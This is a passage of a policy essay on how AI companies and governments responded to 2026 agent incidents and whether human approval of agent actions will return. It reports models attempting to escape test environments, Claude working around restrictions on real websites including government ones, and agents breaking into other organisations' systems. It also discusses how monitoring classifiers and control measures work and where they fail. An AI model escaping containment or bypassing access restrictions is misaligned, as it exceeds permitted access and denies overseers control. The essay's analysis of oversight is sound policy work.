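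Anthropic first responded by pausing external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. Both kinds of test were running again by 31 August.

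OpenAI gave people a slightly larger role. According to Fortune (2026), its new monitoring is meant to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Staff can therefore make a judgement before the model is paused, although an agent can do a great deal in half an hour. Anthropic's staff make that judgement after the cut-off, as Nasdaq's do when a trading firm trips its kill switch.

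Neither company wants a person to approve each action in a test, and it is hard to see how anyone could. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first automatic pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read. A person spending one minute on each of those would need more than 75 years of full-time work.

Human approval did return in one part of the response. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Most resumed within weeks, but at the end of August some were still waiting for a person to review them. Such reviews can miss problems. According to the same post, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms earlier in the year, and flawed environments had stayed in use longer than they should have.

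The company asked its testing partners to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, to state in the instructions what is off limits, and to use an automatic monitor that ends any run that goes too far. Partners also have to let the model look for weaknesses in a test environment beforehand, under close human supervision, which gives people a real role in preparing for the tests.

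### Cutting the connection

On 9 October Anthropic reported a milder set of cases, some from everyday internal use. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites, some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

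The UK institute made a similar change. By 23 October, internet access was no longer standard in its cybersecurity tests.

These measures are stricter than an approval step in one way, because an agent without a connection cannot reach a real website even if a tired person would have let it. But they leave no decision for a person to make during the test. They may also be difficult to keep, because an agent meant for use on the internet behaves less naturally without it, so testers learn less about the conditions they care about most. In August Anthropic had already acknowledged that some tests need a connection, and had offered to work out with its partners whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of bounds. Both restrictions were still recent in early December, when Anthropic's was eight weeks old.

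The wider slowdown was limited too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies had paused or slowed some training and releases, but neither was stopping. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents. The models in the tests ran without the safeguards that customers get, which makes the two decisions less contradictory. But the disclosures clearly did not persuade the company that customers should approve more actions by hand.

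### What approval is good for

In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi attribute overseers' inattention to the work itself. When an agent performs well, its overseer sees a long series of harmless requests, and each one makes the next seem less worth reading. If so, replacing a careless overseer with a careful one would help only for a while.

Anthropic's experiment supports this point, because testers' performance fell by more than two-thirds over a session. It also adds evidence from an AI agent to an argument that relied partly on older automation. But no group in the experiment saw only a few requests spread over a long period, so some of the decline may have been ordinary tiredness.

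If Mitchell and her colleagues are right, a company that responds to an accident by adding approval steps could make its oversight worse. Each new approval request takes attention from the others, while the company can say that a person agreed to everything. That person can then be blamed for a failure they had little control over, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Amazon first attributed the December outage to an error by one of its engineers.

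There is still a good case for keeping some approval steps, because few actions need one. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, so the figure is rough. But at that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would need approval for about four of them. People could give four requests proper attention, so the evidence about fatigue is a weak argument against such a system.

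People also seem to give better answers when the question is worth asking. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they read them. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user can judge better than any classifier. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but had wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. An instruction to "clean up" a set of changes might or might not include permission to overwrite the project's history, and the simplest way to find out is to ask.

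A person may also fail in different ways from the model. An agent and its classifier often come from the same company, and may share a blind spot that none of the company's tests has revealed. In the experiment with paid testers, human review added almost nothing to the classifier, but the researchers had chosen commands that were clearly dangerous. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about unforeseen failures, which are the main reason to have a person review commands.

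But someone has to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to need human approval, and the agent's designers will sometimes get that wrong. Kiro's approval step failed because of a permission setting. A company that asks for approval only at a few well-chosen points needs those settings to be right, so it also needs good automatic rules.

### Outcomes after a few months

| Response | Began | Part left to people | Outcome so far |
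|---|---|---|---|
| Replit separates live data from the agent's work | July 2025 | Users can plan with the agent before it acts | Repair |
| AWS requires peer review for access to live systems | After December 2025 | A second person must agree | Approval strengthened; too early to call a reversal |
| Amazon's reported senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | March 2026 | A senior engineer must agree | The same, if the rule applies as reported |
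| Anthropic's classifier for tests | August 2026 | Staff hear about a block afterwards | Repair, after a short halt in testing |
| OpenAI's alerts with an automatic pause | Summer 2026 | Staff have a limited time to resolve an alert | Repair |
| Anthropic and the UK institute restrict internet access in tests | By October 2026 | No new decisions | Repair that takes access away from the agent |

Auto mode is missing from the table because it did not follow any single accident, but it comes close to an advance. Anthropic kept a log of internal incidents in which its agents had gone too far, including an attempt to alter a live database, and used it to work out what auto mode's classifier should block. The same log could have led Anthropic to ask people to check more carefully, but it decided that they would not and built the classifier to check for them.

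Amazon's two measures are the only ones that give a person lasting power to reject a change before it takes effect, and both apply to the company's own engineers. They also fit the conditions under which operators returned elsewhere, since Amazon can require them across its whole workforce, already employs the reviewers, and can usually delay a software change by an hour. Their main weakness is that each review slows work that the company bought AI tools to speed up.

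The longest follow-up in the table is 17 months, and most are under a year, which may be too short to tell a pause from a reversal. Washington's Metro had driven its trains by hand for eleven years and the change still looked like a reversal, but it turned out to be a pause. The answer may come sooner for agents than it did for trains, because one test of a lasting change is whether it survives a round of new equipment, and AI companies release new models every few months. If Amazon's senior engineers are still signing off AI-assisted changes, the practice has already lasted through several generations of AI tools.

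## Will agent incidents lead governments to require human oversight?

Amazon can drop its sign-off rule at any time. A law requiring someone to approve an agent's riskier actions would be harder to undo and would also bind competitors who might save money by skipping the step. The longest-lasting gains for operators, on Canadian freight trains and in American nuclear plants, had this kind of legal backing.

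### Warning shots and policy windows

People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for a harmful or alarming event that moves governments to act before something much worse happens. Hinton's prediction of a Chernobyl-scale disaster that makes people pay attention is one version. The reasoning is that the worst dangers of AI seem abstract, and politicians will take them seriously once they have seen real damage.

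Political scientists call such events "focusing events", a term John Kingdon introduced in a 1984 book about how issues reach the American government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon described three streams of activity: problems competing for attention, policies that people propose as solutions, and politics, which includes the national mood and the parties in power. When the three come together, they open a short window for change. A disaster mainly affects the problem stream.

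People have often written the solution before the accident happens. Kingdon built on a 1972 model of how organisations make decisions, which included "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a line quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). American regulators could approve circuit breakers for single stocks five weeks after the flash crash partly because breakers for the whole market already existed.

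Thomas Birkland, a co-author of *During Disaster*, made Kingdon's idea precise enough to test. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much influence it will have. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings get much attention but seldom change the law. When a new law does pass, it may do little more than give existing programmes more money.

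The agent incidents of 2026 fit this definition in part. They did little damage but suggested that worse was possible. They had no single location, and Anthropic found several of them only by searching its records. However, DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which one-off events tended not to create an opportunity for policy change, while repeated experience of a problem did. Two leading AI companies reported incidents within months of each other, which is more likely to prompt a government to act than a single case.

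Birkland has since become more cautious. In a draft conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he called his original theory "rather mechanistic" and wrote that an event does not guarantee any change. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create a new policy by itself. He also argued that a large event becomes a symbol that each side can use for its own purposes. If Birkland is right, the effect of agent incidents will depend heavily on what governments were already planning. By 2026 those plans mostly involved testing models and collecting incident reports, and few people were proposing laws about approval steps.

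### Reasons to doubt that an incident will be enough

People may not recognize that AI caused an incident. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development imagine an AI system that runs life-support machines and lets patients die in several hospitals. In their scenario, one hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the common cause. In a real case, Amazon and unnamed employees still disagree about whether AI caused the company's December 2025 outage.

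An incident may also fail to alarm enough people. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the systems that control the pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. Public alarm depended more on the queues than on how dangerous the attack was.

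Even an alarmed government may respond with more technology rather than more human oversight. *Will there be warning shots?* predicts AI companies will argue that a disaster shows the need for smarter systems. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025. After disrupting a hacking campaign that relied on Claude, it said the abilities that helped the attackers also made the model valuable for defence. Earlier sections called this response an advance, and it isn't necessarily wrong. If attackers have capable agents, a hospital that defends itself without them is probably worse off.

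Other writers on AI safety think that governments may act without a disaster. They argue that politicians would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, so they have a personal reason to prevent one, and that governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons very early. This is a reasonable argument about limits on the most powerful models. But few politicians will feel personally threatened by a deleted database, so it gives little reason to expect a rule about who approves a coding agent's commands.

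### What four earlier crises produced

AI governance writers have compared four crises to see whether warning shots lead to international agreements.

Chernobyl is the strongest example. The reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, countries had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts to draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member.

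Three Mile Island led to no treaty because the damage stayed within one country. But the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, and that body became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl.

Scientists first warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 helped produce the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the United Nations had a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a large manufacturer of the chemicals, had developed profitable substitutes. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but the resulting pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

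The comparison suggests that an international agreement is more likely when a competent institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align and a solution is ready. For AI, institutions are currently weak, and governments' interests are poorly aligned because the United States and China are competing. But the comparison uses well-known cases, so it cannot show how often warning shots lead to agreements. It also looks at treaties, whereas one country can require human oversight on its own.

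Even the conventions adopted after Chernobyl covered only what governments should do after an accident. They left control-room staffing to each country.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Union's new enforcement powers took effect within weeks of OpenAI's first disclosure in July. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, has been able to demand information and seek fines under the AI Act.

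In October the office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

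Virkkunen also said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The EU AI Office's questions are about containment and testing, although this statement sounds like a call for approval steps. A company could answer all of the questions well with a sealed test environment and an automatic monitor.

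The EU may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that it applies to them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act covers the agents that customers use but not the tests in which agents broke into other organisations' systems.

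The Commission can also have outsiders examine a model. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give access and how the Commission selects independent experts. These experts would study the model and report on it but not approve its actions. The office's own staff is small. Before the new powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety.

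### The American consumer inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating the same two companies. It sent each a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

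The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits cases where a company told customers its agent was safer than it was. It is less suited to deciding how much an agent may do unsupervised, because a company that honestly advertises an agent with no approval steps deceives nobody. The FTC would then have to show that the product was unfair.

A settlement could still change how the companies work. In past privacy cases, the FTC has made firms such as Google hire outside assessors for 20 years. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Those changes could include more approval steps, but they could equally include a better classifier, which Anthropic has said it trusts more for everyday use.

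### Rival bills in Congress

American lawmakers have made several proposals, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It is very probably the plan that three House members, one of them a Republican, announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

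Making firms liable for the harm they do to others might indirectly bring human operators back. The invented firm in an earlier section would then find an operator worth hiring, even after the automatic fix, if the operator prevented half of all accidents. But an operator who caught dangerous actions only as often as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment would save the firm about $0.5 million a year, roughly half what the post costs, so it would not hire one. Liability would therefore favour human approval mainly where people do it well, such as when they review only a few important decisions a day.

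Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require officials to approve an advanced model before a company releases it. They would approve each model only once, and it might then take billions of actions that nobody approves. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack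 or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

Knight Capital's loss would have been less than half of that damage threshold, and none of the agent incidents described in the previous section came close to it. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could close an open policy window and prevent stronger rules later. Kingdon's theory makes this a serious worry, since attention tends to move on once Congress has passed something. Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft after criticism from safety advocates, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

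### A human-oversight rule from before the incidents

The clearest legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024, before any of these incidents. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. The person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

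This gives people authority without making them approve each decision, except when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. In that case, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

The EU postponed Article 14, which was due to apply from August 2026, to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act classifies systems by what people use them for, and its high-risk list includes screening job applicants but not programming. An ordinary coding agent will therefore usually not need a human overseer, even if it can delete a company's database.

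| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Person in the agent's decisions? | Outside evaluators? | Technical safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's inquiry | Assessing replies | No | Possible, with access to the model | Possible |
| FTC's inquiry | Gathering evidence | No | Possible in a settlement | Possible |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No, though liability may encourage it | Yes, inside the company | Possible, including limits on capabilities |
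| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Only before a model's release | Yes | As a condition of approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No | Yes | No binding federal standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | No | Yes, and companies may pay them | Not directly |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Applies from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk uses | No | Yes, including a way to stop the system |

The measures that followed the incidents are mostly about examining models and companies, as Birkland's later view would predict. A bigger incident could change that, especially if a person had clearly been about to stop the agent but could not. But on current evidence, governments seem much more likely to require evaluators and incident reports than human approval of an agent's actions.

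### How agents differ from aircraft and trains

Most of the evidence about what follows an accident comes from machines that do one job under a regulator that knows the job well. Agents differ in several ways, and only some of these differences make a return of human control less likely.

The variety of work agents do counts against a single law on when a person must approve their actions. A regulator can require two pilots because every airline cockpit needs much the same work done, but the same agent might fix a program and then answer customers, and a rule that suits one task would not suit the other. This variety matters less in fields that have their own regulators. A banking supervisor, for example, could require a person to approve large payments whether an agent or an ordinary program prepared them.

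Companies also update agents quickly, which shortens any pause. Airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the first 737 MAX crash, to fit improved sensor software to older MAX aircraft, whereas Replit announced its main repair within days. An employer has little reason to bring people back if the fix will arrive next week. Fast updates also make it hard for the law to keep up. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, by which time a company releasing a new model every three months would have released six. But frequent changes also make a good safety record a less reliable guide to the current model, which is an argument for keeping people involved permanently.

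Responsibility for an agent is spread over many firms. One company trains the model, another builds a product with it, and a third gives the product access to its files. In the cases where operators returned to older machines, somebody could order the change for a whole system or industry. Nobody can do that for every agent, especially when users can download a model and remove its approval steps themselves. But a handful of companies supply the most capable models, and when one of them changes a default setting, it affects a large share of users. Anthropic replaced most approval steps by changing a default, and a regulator could restore them by requiring a different one.

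Knowledge of accidents is scattered too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares AI with nine industries that report incidents and finds a useful parallel in pesticides. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and government agencies each know about some of the harm, so the United States collects reports from all of them. A similar system for agents would give researchers the record of small accidents they lack, though it would not put anyone in charge of the agents.

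The lack of a licensing regulator is probably the strongest reason to doubt that governments will require human approval of agents' actions. European rules already required two pilots, so manufacturers who wanted to remove one had to prove that flying would remain as safe. With agents, companies can usually remove approval steps unless someone shows that they shouldn't, and it is hard to produce evidence of a rare danger before it happens. The MONITOR Act would shift the burden of proof to companies for the release of a model, but not for each permission a customer gives it.

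Logs make agent incidents easier to investigate. Searchers needed 23 months to find Air France 447's recorders, whereas an AI company can search millions of an agent's past actions within weeks. Governments are more likely to respond when the cause is clear. Logs also make it easier to review actions afterwards, which may weaken the case for requiring human approval in advance, except for actions that cannot be undone.

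However, the company normally holds the logs and decides what to disclose. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work for both learning and punishment, because people who fear fines report less. This is why NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary safety reports for American aviation. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and now face inquiries on two continents. The inquiries may be justified, but other companies could conclude that it is safer to search their logs less thoroughly.

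Finally, a company can change an agent's permissions overnight. The person who would approve the agent's actions is often already at the keyboard, so the company does not have to recruit operators or install controls, as a railway might. Restoring human control is therefore much easier than it was on most older machines, and removing it again is just as easy. The Washington Metro also switched to manual driving within a day, but it needed its safety commission's consent to switch back, which helped keep drivers in control for years. No company currently needs anyone's consent to turn off an approval step for a coding agent. A government that wanted such steps to last could require companies to show that an agent is safe without them before removing them.
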